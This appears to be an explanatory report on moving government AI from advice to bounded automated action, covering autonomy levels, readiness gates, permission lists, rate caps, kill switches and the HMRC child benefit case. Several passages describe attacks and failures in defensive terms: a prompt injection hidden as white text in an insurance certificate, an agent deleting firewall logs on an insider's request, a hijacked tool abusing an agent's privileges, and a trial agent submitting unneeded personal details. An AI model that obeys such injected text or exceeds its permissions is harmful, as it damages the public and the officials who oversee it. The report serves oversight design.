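# Moving government AI from advice to limited automated action: stages, readiness gates and the evidence for them

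## What it means to move AI in government from advice to action

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to help officials with tasks such as summarising files, drafting letters and flagging suspicious claims, and an official still decides what happens next. Some governments now plan or test systems that also carry out part of the work, such as sending a letter or changing a record, before an official has approved it. These systems are usually AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by planning steps and using other software, such as a database or an email account, to complete them.

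An official who spots a mistake in an AI-written draft corrects it before sending it, but a mistake in an automated decision reaches the applicant first, and the office finds out later, if at all. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed that offices move from advice to automated action in stages and meet set conditions before each new one.

### Three stages in one office

A hypothetical licensing office receives 100,000 renewal applications a year from electricians. For each one, an official checks the form, the fee, the insurance certificate and the disciplinary record, then renews the licence, refuses to renew it or asks for a missing document. At ten minutes an application, the work takes nearly 17,000 hours a year.

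The office might begin with an *advisory system*, which informs, drafts or recommends while an official makes every decision. The system reads the insurance certificate and shows the official the expiry date, or finds the rule that covers an unusual case. The official still opens every file and enters every decision, so switching the system off would slow the office down but change little else.

At the *approval stage*, the system prepares a proposed outcome, the reasons for it and a letter ready to send, and an official must approve the decision before it takes effect. If checking takes two minutes where the full job took ten, the yearly total falls to about 3,300 hours. But an official who spends only two minutes on a file relies much more on the system having read it correctly.

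*Bounded automated action* is a decision or action that takes effect without prior human approval, within fixed limits on scope, value and permissions. The office might let the system renew a licence when every record matches and nobody has complained about the electrician, but not refuse one. Suppose 60,000 applications a year meet those conditions. Those electricians get their licences within minutes, and the other 40,000 applications go to officials as before. If the system wrongly renews one licence in 200, then 300 electricians a year will hold licences they should not have, without any official having looked at their files.

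An office can be at all three stages at once. It could let the system renew simple cases, have it prepare moderately difficult ones for approval, and use it only for advice on possible refusals. So it makes more sense to assign a stage to each kind of case than to the whole office.

A *readiness gate* is a set of conditions that must be met, and a named authority who must agree, before a system moves to the next stage. In the licensing office, the head of licensing might have to sign off, and might refuse until staff show they can cancel a wrongful renewal within a day. The office can gather evidence for the head's decision by *shadow running*, in which the system decides live cases without effect and staff compare its decisions with those of officials. Three months of shadow running on every application would produce about 25,000 pairs of decisions. Where the two decisions differ, someone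 has to work out which was right, because officials make mistakes too.

### Capability, permission and measured performance

"The AI is ready" can mean several things, and arguments about automation often slide from one to another.

*Capability* is what a model can do on tests or at its best, apart from any particular office's work. A supplier might show the licensing office that its model correctly reads 97% of the documents in a standard test. *Permission* is what an organisation allows a system to do. The office might let the system read the licence register but give it no means of changing entries, even though the model could do so. *Measured performance* is how often and how badly a deployed system errs on an office's actual cases. Staff who recheck a sample of files might find that the system misreads one insurance certificate in 40 because a large local insurer prints the issue date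 where others print the expiry date.

The office cannot infer capability, permission or measured performance from the other two. A new model can raise capability overnight, but the office still will not know how well it handles a particular insurer's certificates. A manager can widen permission in an afternoon by changing a setting. Measuring performance takes longer, because evidence about rare errors builds up only as fast as cases come in and somebody checks them.

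### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the fullest case for separating an agent's permission to act from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the differences with a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and is asked each time for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

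An *operator* plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. A *collaborator* edits a plan that the agent has drafted, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any moment. A *consultant* no longer controls the work directly but can comment, pause the agent or request changes. The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and expert knowledge as it goes. It contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past alone, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and receives a finished report from the agent.

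Only the user's role changes from one level to the next, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can run a strong model at a low level by making it consult the user before every action, or a weak one at a high level if the task is simple and well defined. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. An office therefore has two separate controls, one over what the system can access or change and one over how often a person must step in.

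This argument rests on sketched examples, not an experiment, and the separation between capability and autonomy is less clear when Feng and colleagues turn to measurement. They propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement round by round until it passes a chosen score. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. A better model could therefore raise an agent's level even if its developers changed nothing else. The claim is safest when read as one about permission, because somebody still chooses how much the model may do alone, however good it is.

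Despite the similar name, Feng and colleagues' "approver" level is closer to bounded automated action than to the approval stage. In the licensing office, an agent at this level would renew most licences by itself and call an official only when it was stuck or when a step counted as consequential, whereas at the approval stage an official signs every decision. Feng and colleagues list as open questions how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to keep a disengaged user from approving whatever appears on the screen.

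A plainer ladder, written for civil servants, appears in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Its example is scheduling a meeting:

| Level in the Canadian guide | What the system does | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests available times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | Advisory |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval | Approval |
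| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting under delegated permissions, logs its actions and notifies the user | Bounded automated action |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes in people's availability, proposes or makes changes within set constraints, and passes exceptions to a person | Bounded automated action, if it makes the changes itself |

The Government of Canada calls the system at the second level "more capable" than the one at the first, and describes the whole progression as an increase in capability. But its calendar example better fits Feng and colleagues' account, because software that can find a free hour can usually send the invitation too. The first three levels differ mostly in what the software is allowed to do. Only the fourth, where the system has to notice changes and respond to them, clearly requires more capability. Elsewhere in the guide, the Government of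 Canada supports extending permission gradually, as confidence and experience with human oversight grow, though in many settings it wants public servants to keep the final decisions.

### Where the idea of a gate comes from

Engineers and product managers used gates long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1964, with Congress angry about the failure of the Ranger 6 moon probe, managers at NASA began to plan new projects in phases, from early studies to flight hardware. NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) said the purpose was to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit. Clear decision points also made projects easier to stop. According to the history *On Mars*, phased planning helped force the redirection and then the termination of Voyager, a costly plan for a Mars lander. The management scholar Robert Cooper developed a version for companies called Stage-Gate.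 Cooper's *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System* defines a gate as a "go/kill" decision made after each stage by the senior managers who own the resources needed for the next one. By the 1990s the method had a reputation for delay, and Cooper (1994), in *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, called the existing systems too time-consuming and too bureaucratic. The closest ancestor of a readiness gate is probably the Key Decision Point in NASA's later rules. NASA's *General FAQs* says that a specified Decision Authority determines at this point whether a project is ready for its next phase. A gate for government AI releases permission rather than the money released by a company's gate, and an office may need to take that permission back after the system has gone live.

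### Where governments stand in late 2026

Most government AI is still advisory. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 36 of its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), and all but one used AI somewhere in government. Generative AI mostly served staff. Twenty countries used it to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and search, and 15 used it to produce reports or summaries for decision-makers. The survey leaves out the United States and Germany, and much of its data covers only 2023 and 2024, before many of the current plans for agents were made.

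Japan shows how quickly a government can go from offering an advisory tool to planning automated action. In May 2026 its Digital Agency opened a generative AI service to about 100,000 government employees and said it aimed to reach 180,000 eventually (*Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"*, 2026). That same month the news outlet fnnews (2026), drawing on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported plans to add autonomous AI to the same platform for more than 500 tasks, including drafting budget requests and handling applications. The Digital Agency would try it first, and other ministries would follow.

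Officials from several governments have since formed an OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government. In *Governing with agentic AI*, published on 25 September 2026, they wrote that AI "capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements needed" to keep systems safe, secure and trustworthy. This was their shared view, given on their own behalf and not the OECD's, and they did not try to measure the gap. On governance, the OECD's survey found that only 14 of the 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audited systems afterwards. Half said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of likely savings or efficiency, yet only 10 had measured the impact of any use of AI in government. A country that has not measured impact has little measured performance to show at a readiness gate.

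Hardly anyone proposes removing all limits. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), by Merve Hickok, Rentaro Iida and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 organisations, including developers, companies and public bodies. According to a Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and they commonly required a person to approve irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data. The sample is small and uneven (74 organisations were invited, and nine of the 25 that accepted were Japanese), so it doesn't give a reliable picture of governments in general. But it suggests that the practical dispute is over where to set the limits and what should justify changing them.

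Suppose the licensing office has spent a year at the approval stage and now wants the system to renew simple licences alone. There are three main views on how to decide whether it should. The first relies on *measured performance*, meaning how often the system has been wrong on this office's own renewals, how serious the errors were and whether staff could correct them. The second relies on *capability and deadlines*. Its supporters say that if current models can do the work and the minister has fixed a date, the office should begin and deal with problems as they appear. The third relies on *law and the kind of decision*. Refusing a licence can end someone's livelihood, so on this view an official must decide it even if the system is wrong less often than officials are, while the system may handle routine renewals if the law allows it.

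## How automated action is kept within limits

Before the licensing office lets its system renew anything alone, it has to decide what the system can reach and how staff will correct its mistakes. The Government of Canada builds its guide on agents around two principles. Under *bounded autonomy*, an agent has tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope, which lowers the chance of a harmful action. *Recoverability*, the ability to pause a system, undo its actions and return affected cases to a correct state, matters once a harmful action has happened, and the government tells departments to assume that agents, tools or credentials may eventually be compromised.

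The World Economic Forum (2026) had used "bounded autonomy" more loosely a month earlier, to mean a mix of deliberate permissions, human involvement and openness about how decisions are made. The Canadian version is easier to check because someone can read a list of permissions.

### Limits on access and actions

The strictest limit is *read-only access*, which lets an agent view records and draft text but not send, publish or change anything. The Government of Canada recommends it as the default where possible, with the power to act added only for the step that needs it. In the licensing office, the system might be able to extend a licence's expiry date but only read the rest of the register. This limits the damage from ordinary mistakes and from *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an electrician could add white text to an insurance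 certificate telling the system to clear a disciplinary record, but the system couldn't do so without permission to edit those records. An agent that can read sensitive files and send email might still leak them, so the guide's example of a document-scanning agent also has external sharing off by default.

A *list of permitted actions* prevents an agent from doing anything that isn't on it. Six cyber security agencies from five countries give a hypothetical example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both because its permissions allow both. A list that included patching but not deletion would have prevented it from deleting the logs.

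Such a list is much more useful if it sits outside the model. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), prefers access controls to written instructions, because a model may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. GovStack, an international initiative that writes specifications for digital government, applies a similar idea to data. Its *Technical Step-by-Step Implementation Guide* recommends that services accept only a fixed set of values, so that an agent can't invent a plausible status such as "Partially_OK" when the only valid ones are success and failure. Lists also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up, since an attacker can then exploit an approval that no longer holds.

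*Caps on value and rate* limit the harm a permitted action can do. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. A rate cap limits how many actions the system can take in a given period. The licensing office's 60,000 automatic renewals come to about 240 each working day, so the office could cap the system at 300 a day. If a faulty update one morning made the system renew every application it received, at most 300 bad renewals would go through that day. The cap does not lower the error rate. It only gives staff more time to catch the fault, which is useful if somebody checks the results daily.

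### Limits on which decisions the system takes

An office also has to choose which decisions to automate. GovStack's *The Governance Model* sets out three tiers, as part of an *AI Readiness Guide* that is still open for feedback and binds no government:

- **Informational** services, such as transit schedules and library catalogues, are low risk, and agents can compose answers freely.
- **Transactional** services, such as changing an address or renewing a vehicle registration, are medium risk. The person for whom the agent acts must log in with strong authentication. The service must also cope with repeated requests, so that an agent that gets no reply and tries again doesn't pay twice.
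- **Decision-making** services, such as welfare grants, visa approvals and tax audits, are high risk. The system must record the policy and logic behind each outcome, and a person must review it before it takes effect.

Under this scheme, an electrician's licence renewal would probably be in the same tier as vehicle renewals. But the scheme assigns each service to a single tier, even though the stakes often depend on the outcome. Refusing a renewal would be in the same tier as granting one, and a welfare grant that gives an applicant everything she asked for would still have to wait for an official.

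*Automating only favourable decisions* means letting the system approve cases and sending the rest to an official. The licensing office's system, for example, can renew licences but not refuse them. Canada's immigration department has used this design for some visa applications, though in some countries the law bars automating any decision that involves discretion, even a favourable one.

The design stops software from wrongly taking something away from a person, but wrong approvals still harm people. An electrician whose insurance has lapsed keeps working in people's homes, and a claimant who is overpaid may get a repayment demand months later. Wrong approvals are also harder to find, because an electrician will complain about a mistaken refusal but has no reason to report a mistaken renewal. The office may never learn of the mistake unless staff recheck a sample of approvals.

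### Sending doubtful cases to officials

Some applications look approvable but leave some doubt, perhaps because a scan is blurred or a name doesn't quite match. A system can give each case a confidence score, and the office can set a *confidence threshold*. The system decides the cases that score above the threshold and sends the rest to officials. Lowering the threshold raises *coverage*, the share of cases the system decides itself.

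The figures below are invented. They compare a strict threshold with a looser one for the office's 100,000 yearly applications.

| | Cases the system decides | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold (60% coverage) | 60,000 | 0.2% | 120 |
| Looser threshold (80% coverage) | 80,000 | 0.6% | 480 |
| Cases added by the change | 20,000 | 1.8% | 360 |

The 20,000 added cases have an error rate of 1.8%, nine times that of the original 60,000. The head of licensing would miss this by looking only at the overall error rate, which rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, still well under 1%. The original cases are the same under both thresholds and still contain 120 errors, so the other 360 of the 480 errors all come from the added cases. For any such change in threshold that moves coverage from *c*₁ to *c*₂ and the overall error rate from *e*₁ to *e*₂, the error rate in the added cases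 is (*c*₂*e*₂ − *c*₁*e*₁) ÷ (*c*₂ − *c*₁).

Whether a 1.8% error rate is too high depends on how many of the same 20,000 files officials would get wrong. If they would get 1% wrong, automation adds 160 mistakes a year and saves about 3,300 hours of work, at ten minutes a file. If they would get 2.5% wrong, because these cases are hard for anyone, automation prevents 140 mistakes a year.

A confidence threshold works only if the score reflects how likely the system is to be right. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that developers typically train language models to produce output like the material people rate highly, rather than to identify questions beyond their knowledge. The system that misreads the local insurer's certificates may do so with high confidence every time, and no threshold will catch that error. The agencies also want designers or operators, not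 the agent, to decide when a case needs human approval. A threshold only partly meets that demand, because the office sets the cut-off but the software produces the score. A fixed rule, such as sending an official every application from an electrician with a complaint on file, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a score.

### Keeping a record and stopping the system

Staff can't undo a mistake until they know which cases it affected. If the licensing office discovers the misread certificates in March, it needs a list of every renewal that relied on one. The Government of Canada therefore asks departments to log all of an agent's actions in a system the agent can't change. Otherwise the agent could destroy the evidence, by accident or because someone told it to, as with the firewall logs.

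Even an intact log can fail to reveal an attack. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the trusted agent's identity.

An *external stop control*, or kill switch, guards against an agent that is malfunctioning or under someone else's control. Staff can't rely on such an agent to stop itself, so the switch has to work independently of it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency pairs kill switches with rollback to the last known safe state. The Government of Canada suggests that managers track how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix a problem and how many cases are affected. It also tells departments to pause an agent when its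 accountable owner leaves, unless they reassign or deactivate it. A stop control prevents further actions but doesn't undo those already taken, such as sending letters.

### When an official must confirm an action

Under the Canadian guide's default rule, a person should review or confirm any action that changes a system's state, such as sending a message, approving a request, spending money or updating a record. The exception is an action whose expected impact is demonstrably low *and* that is trivial to reverse. Moving an internal meeting probably meets both conditions, but emailing 10,000 electricians doesn't, because nobody can unsend the message. An automatic licence renewal is arguable. Staff can cancel one in minutes, but the office would have to show that a few days of work by an uninsured electrician does little harm.

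Australia gives agencies more discretion. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* statements allow a person either to approve steps as they arise or to monitor the running system and intervene. Agencies must still provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

IMDA reports that the software company Dayos sorted its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request still confirms the fix, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Government cases will often be harder to sort, because a member of the public may not see a mistake until a letter arrives.

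The Government of Canada illustrates its approach with a hypothetical service agent meant only to draft replies and route requests. In its ticketing system, however, some reply and routing actions automatically mark a ticket as resolved. During a surge in demand, the agent triggers closures, some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases. In the better-run version, the agent has a short list of allowed actions and cannot change a ticket's status. An attempt to close a ticket pauses the agent and alerts the team, who can stop it with one click and have a tested way to reopen tickets. When demand surges, the agent again triggers closures, but staff spot them immediately and reopen the cases.

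Oddly, tickets still close in the second version, where the agent supposedly can't change their status. Most likely, one of its permitted actions closes them as a side effect. An office therefore has to test what each permitted action does in connected systems, whatever it is called. The mistake in this example is also unusually easy to fix, since reopening a ticket puts most clients roughly back where they were.

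### Actions that only look reversible

Suppose an agent stops a benefit payment by mistake, and staff restore it with arrears three weeks later. The payment record is now correct. But the claimant has missed the rent, paid a late fee and perhaps received a warning from the landlord, and the benefits office can't reverse any of that.

Something similar happened in Britain in 2025, although HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, said that its staff, not an automated system, made the decisions. HMRC used airline travel data to look for child benefit claimants who might have moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK. It had piloted the method but then dropped an upfront check for evidence of a current UK job. HMRC's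 chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026 involved people who were eligible. HMRC apologised and backdated their payments, which formally reversed the mistake.

HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden, but some told the press about a sudden loss of income and the stress of proving where they lived. By the end of December, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour, leaving roughly 1,000 eligible people with open cases. It could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring a payment, the figure an office would most need to judge how reversible a suspension is.

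A cap on how many enquiries HMRC could open each week could have limited the problem. HMRC opened between 219 and 431 enquiries a week for the first seven weeks, then scaled up. By the end of the mid-October week in which the trouble became clear, it had opened about 18,200. With a cap of 431 a week, the total by then would have been under 4,200. HMRC opened another 5,240 the next week, the most of any week, before stopping at the end of the month. But a cap might have delayed the discovery, because a rise in calls from claimants alerted HMRC to the problem.

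IMDA counts a change as hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. When an office stops a benefit, the obligation is the claimant's rent, which doesn't appear in the office's records. To apply Canada's test of whether an action is trivial to reverse, the office would have to ask whether it can restore a wrongly stopped benefit before the claimant's next bill is due. Where a full "undo" is impossible, the Government of Canada suggests previews, human approvals and clear ways to withdraw or adjust an action. It also wants legal reviews to identify cases where an office shouldn't use an agent.

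Sometimes a delay is enough to make a mistake correctable. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended any payments. It also capped new cases at 50 a week at first and made follow-up calls to claimants. A family that HMRC flags by mistake can now correct the error before payments stop, but some people who have left the country will receive an extra month's payments.

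## Readiness gates in government guidance and research proposals

A readiness gate is the point where someone decides whether a system may start running under limits such as permission lists, caps and stop switches. The Australian state of New South Wales published checklists for AI agents in October 2025 that work much like gates. Singapore's current framework dates from May 2026, and Australia's federal government added its own rules for agents in June. All three describe what agencies should prepare, test and document, but none sets a maximum error rate.

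### Three checklists in New South Wales

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) sets out the most detailed steps. An agency first assesses whether the work suits an AI agent, then completes one checklist before a pilot and another before production (full live use). The guidance is voluntary, but agencies must still follow the state's AI policies and privacy law.

If the licensing office were in New South Wales, it would start with a ten-box checklist about the work itself, covering features such as multi-step reasoning, free-text documents, high volume and unpredictable paths. The more boxes the office ticks, the stronger the case for an agent. Simple renewals would earn only a few ticks, because there are many of them, success is easy to measure, and the insurance certificates need interpreting. But the steps hardly vary, and Digital NSW recommends ordinary scripts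 or workflow software for fixed, rule-based steps. The office might therefore use AI only to read the certificate and have an ordinary program compare the dates and renew the licence, so that staff would have one error-prone step to test instead of a whole agent.

None of the ten boxes in the New South Wales screening concerns the harm a mistake could do, so an agency that stopped there would know only why it might want an agent. The screening counts an unpredictable process as a reason to use one. Singapore's IMDA framework treats some of the features the screening favours as warnings, and lists complexity and autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely. Both can be right, because an agent is often most useful for the work it is most likely to get wrong.

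The pilot checklist has 17 items. The licensing office would write down the agent's purpose, its measures of success and its exit criteria. It would record how long renewals take now, how often officials get them wrong and how satisfied applicants are. It would also decide what the agent may read, write and delete, plan for outages, and make sure it can export a record of each decision in case someone challenges it. Digital NSW advises agencies to begin with low-risk, "safe-to-fail" pilots that give the agent minimal autonomy and keep a person involved.

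The baseline error rate is probably the most valuable item on this list, because without it the office can't tell whether one wrong renewal in 200 is an improvement. Digital NSW includes it, alongside processing time and customer satisfaction, to test return on investment, but doesn't require a particular rate for going further. The term "exit criteria" could mean either the results that let a pilot move to production or the results that should make the office abandon it. An office that wrote down only the first kind would have no agreed point at which to abandon the pilot.

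The office must complete thirteen more items before production, including getting senior approval, updating the risk assessment, setting up active monitoring, training staff and confirming that the pilot improved what it was meant to improve. Staff must also check that manual takeover and rollback work in a realistic environment. In the licensing office, they might switch off a copy of the system at midday, process the waiting applications by hand and restore the register to its state that morning. This rehearsal might reveal problems that a written plan would not, such as the only person who knows how to restore the register being on leave.

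The production checklist also limits each owner to three to five agents unless the agency approves an exemption. This is the only numerical limit in the three checklists. It protects the owner's attention but does not account for how well the agents work or how much they do, so an agent that renews 60,000 licences a year counts the same as one that books meeting rooms.

An office that wants to move from approval to automated action faces a larger gap. An agent can be in full use while an official still approves every renewal. The New South Wales checklists cover the move from a small trial to full use, but they include no separate checklist for removing the official's approval later. The office would have to catch that change through its risk assessment or a scheduled review.

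### Gates tied to the level of autonomy

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) comes closer to making permission itself depend on readiness. Under its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, federal agencies "must not progress beyond early design or experimental stages" until they have confirmed their data quality, governance and security. They must also assess all three as fit for the agent's planned level of autonomy.

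This means the same data can be good enough for one stage and too poor for the next. Suppose 2% of the licensing office's records contain an old email address. If the system only advises, an official might notice that the address doesn't match the application and correct it. If the system renews licences on its own, some electricians will never receive the confirmation, and the office may not find out until they call. The office would have to fix the addresses before allowing this, or have the system send those files to an official.

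DTA has separate criteria for evaluation because a model can process good data incorrectly. Agencies must test agents against unexpected inputs and, as part of this, measure how often each agent completes its tasks successfully. One suggested method is to compare the agent's results with a *ground truth*, a set of cases whose right answers are already known, and calculate measures such as precision and recall.

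*Precision* is the share of the system's renewals that are deserved, and *recall* is the share of deserving applications that it renews. Suppose the office tests the system on 1,000 applications, of which 900 deserve renewal. The system renews 800, of which 796 deserve it. Its precision is 796 ÷ 800, or 99.5%, and its recall is 796 ÷ 900, or about 88%. The four wrong renewals may leave uninsured electricians at work. The other 104 deserving applications go to officials, who can still approve them, so the loss is mostly time. The office can usually raise precision by sending more doubtful files to officials, which lowers recall. DTA sets no minimum for either measure, so two agencies could meet the same criteria while accepting very different numbers of wrong renewals.

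Singapore's IMDA framework, written for companies as well as public bodies, starts with risk. It lists five factors that affect how bad a mistake would be, such as access to sensitive data and whether staff can reverse an action. Five more affect how likely a mistake is, including the agent's autonomy and its exposure to outside systems. The organisation limits the agent's tools and permissions accordingly, then judges whether the remaining risk is "tolerable".

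The organisation also chooses checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's job. For high-risk actions, the organisation can make approvers write down a reason before they accept or reject a request. If no approver is available, the default should be not to proceed.

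Before launch, IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes its task, follows the organisation's procedures, asks for approval when it should, and uses the right tools with the right inputs. Testers should repeat the same cases, because an agent may handle an application correctly one time and wrongly the next.

A joint trial by Google and three Singapore government bodies shows why testers should check an agent's individual steps. One agent in the trial, which operated a web browser as a person would, helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it entered personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated those details as relevant, or treated everything it had received as required. If the testers had checked only whether the agent completed the form, they could have counted those runs as successes.

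IMDA recommends a gradual rollout after testing, beginning with trained users, safer tools or lower-risk systems, as Singapore's GovTech did with its coding assistants. It also suggests a full governance review for material changes, such as "autonomy adjustments". If the licensing office had run its agent with human approval for a year, removing that approval would count as a material change and need review, even if the software stayed the same.

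### Whether the institution is ready

AI projects sometimes stall because the agency isn't ready for them, even when the technology is promising. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two such projects in a large public education system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs so that schools can identify children who may need a referral. The team collected data and began developing a model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at several sites and work around the school calendar. The system has reached about a dozen schools.

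The other project analyses recordings of children reading and speaking for early signs of learning problems. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referring children. Making the model more accurate would not have met these demands, except perhaps the comparison.

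Legara and colleagues use these cases to derive five conditions for the institution: workable approvals and operations, adequate data, enough qualified people to oversee the system, funding beyond the pilot, and legal clarity. They then sort shortfalls into those that block deployment, those that restrict it to a pilot, and those that allow it to proceed with closer monitoring. Doubt about whether schools may legally share data could stop a project, while a lack of trained operators might only keep it at the pilot stage.

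Two cases can't show that an institution meeting all five conditions will succeed, and Legara and colleagues don't claim they do. Both systems only support decisions by people, so the cases are indirect evidence about automation. But staffing matters at least as much once a system acts alone. The licensing office would still need officials for the 40,000 applications it doesn't automate, and enough spare staff to take over the other 60,000 if the system failed. If it had already cut those jobs, it couldn't carry out its manual takeover plan.

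Dmitrii Krivosheev defines readiness as a property of "AI plus governance" and proposes a model with six phases. The AI first observes the organisation (*observational embedding*) and then advises it (*architectural advisory*). The organisation sets up a formal way to judge that advice (*institutionalised adjudication*) and checks the resulting changes (*structural validation*). The AI takes a controlled part in decisions only after these four phases (*controlled node participation*). In the last phase, the arrangement keeps adapting (*dynamic structural optimisation*).

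The advice in this model concerns how an organisation makes decisions rather than single cases. In the licensing office, the AI might propose checking the insurance certificate before the fee, because more applications fail on insurance. The office would be ready for the next phase if it could judge such proposals properly and absorb the changes at an acceptable level of risk. A better AI wouldn't make the office ready if nobody had the time or authority to assess its proposals. Krivosheev presents the model as a conceptual template for many sectors and doesn't report a trial of it. Anyone using it as a gate would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

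Cities have a more basic problem, since many lack the staff to run an elaborate gate at all. Yigitcanlar and colleagues, at the Queensland University of Technology's Urban AI Hub, proposed a stage-gate framework for them in the journal *Smart Cities* in May 2026. It divides the governance of a city's AI into planning, deployment and oversight, with criteria to meet before a system moves on. In a summary of the work, Human x AI Europe's *Governing Urban AI from the Frontline* (2026), the organisers of an AI conference in Vienna turn it into three practical questions for every gate:

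- Who owns the system when it fails?
- How will the city detect drift, meaning a gradual change in the system's behaviour or accuracy?
- What is the rollback plan?

If an agency can't answer all three questions, the project doesn't advance. A city with three IT staff could use this test immediately, which is an advantage over a list of 17 items. But a bad system can pass. The licensing office could name its head of licensing as owner, recheck 50 renewals every week and keep a tested way to cancel mistakes, while the system got one renewal in ten wrong. The weekly check would reveal the problem, but the three questions don't set an error rate at which the office would have to act.

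### Who signs, and what sends a system back

A readiness gate needs a named authority as well as conditions, but the government documents give little detail about who that authority should be. Digital NSW calls for senior approval before production but doesn't say how senior. DTA requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them over several steps, but its rule on data doesn't identify who confirms that the data is fit. IMDA suggests that senior leaders define which uses are allowed and that product teams handle testing, and leaves each organisation to arrange the final approval.

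The federal Australian rule has the strongest wording, but it is unclear how binding it is. DTA calls the addendum "best practice guidance" but also expects agencies to apply it. A project manager who reads "must not progress" will probably stop, though one under pressure to launch could cite the words "best practice" as a reason to continue.

The documents are vaguer still about *demotion*, which means returning a system to an earlier stage, with less permission, after its performance falls or its conditions change. In New South Wales, the agent's owner sets the failure thresholds. DTA requires periodic review and re-validation. IMDA is the most specific and lists four kinds of trigger for a change review: technical changes such as a new model, changes in the surroundings, falling performance and new legal requirements. But a review doesn't itself demote the agent, which can go on renewing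 licences while the review is pending unless the office also suspends it.

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) treats readiness as a changing state. A system can be deployable, conditional, restricted, blocked, under escalated review or in need of repair. It can be downgraded if its results become unstable for one group of people, then regain its earlier status after a successful fix and reassessment. For example, if an insurer redesigned its certificates in June and the licensing system started misreading them, the office could restrict the system to other insurers' customers, correct the fault, retest it and restore the old permission in August. The classification is meant to inform people's decisions, so someone would still have to impose the restriction.

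The table compares the main gates on these points.

| Gate | What the agency has to show | Who approves | Does it bind? | Numerical limit | What sends a system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital NSW | Suitable work, a baseline and exit criteria; then pilot gains and a tested manual takeover | Senior management, rank unspecified | No | Three to five agents per owner by default | Failure thresholds set by the agent's owner |
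| DTA | Data quality, governance and security that fit the level of autonomy | Unspecified | Agencies are expected to apply it, but it is called best practice | None | Periodic re-validation, with no fixed trigger |
| IMDA | Tolerable remaining risk, approval checkpoints and tests of the whole workflow | Each organisation decides | No | None | A review after set triggers, such as falling performance |
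| Legara and colleagues | Five conditions in the institution | An authority the institution defines | No, a research proposal | None, by choice | Covers only the period before wider rollout |
| Municipal stage-gate, as summarised by Human x AI Europe | An owner, a way to detect drift and a rollback plan | Unspecified | No, a research proposal | None | The city's own rollback plan and criteria for retirement |
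| Krivosheev | An institution able to judge the AI's proposals and absorb the changes | The institution's own process | No, a research proposal | No figure for acceptable risk | By implication, changes the institution can't absorb |

### Who should set the acceptable error rate

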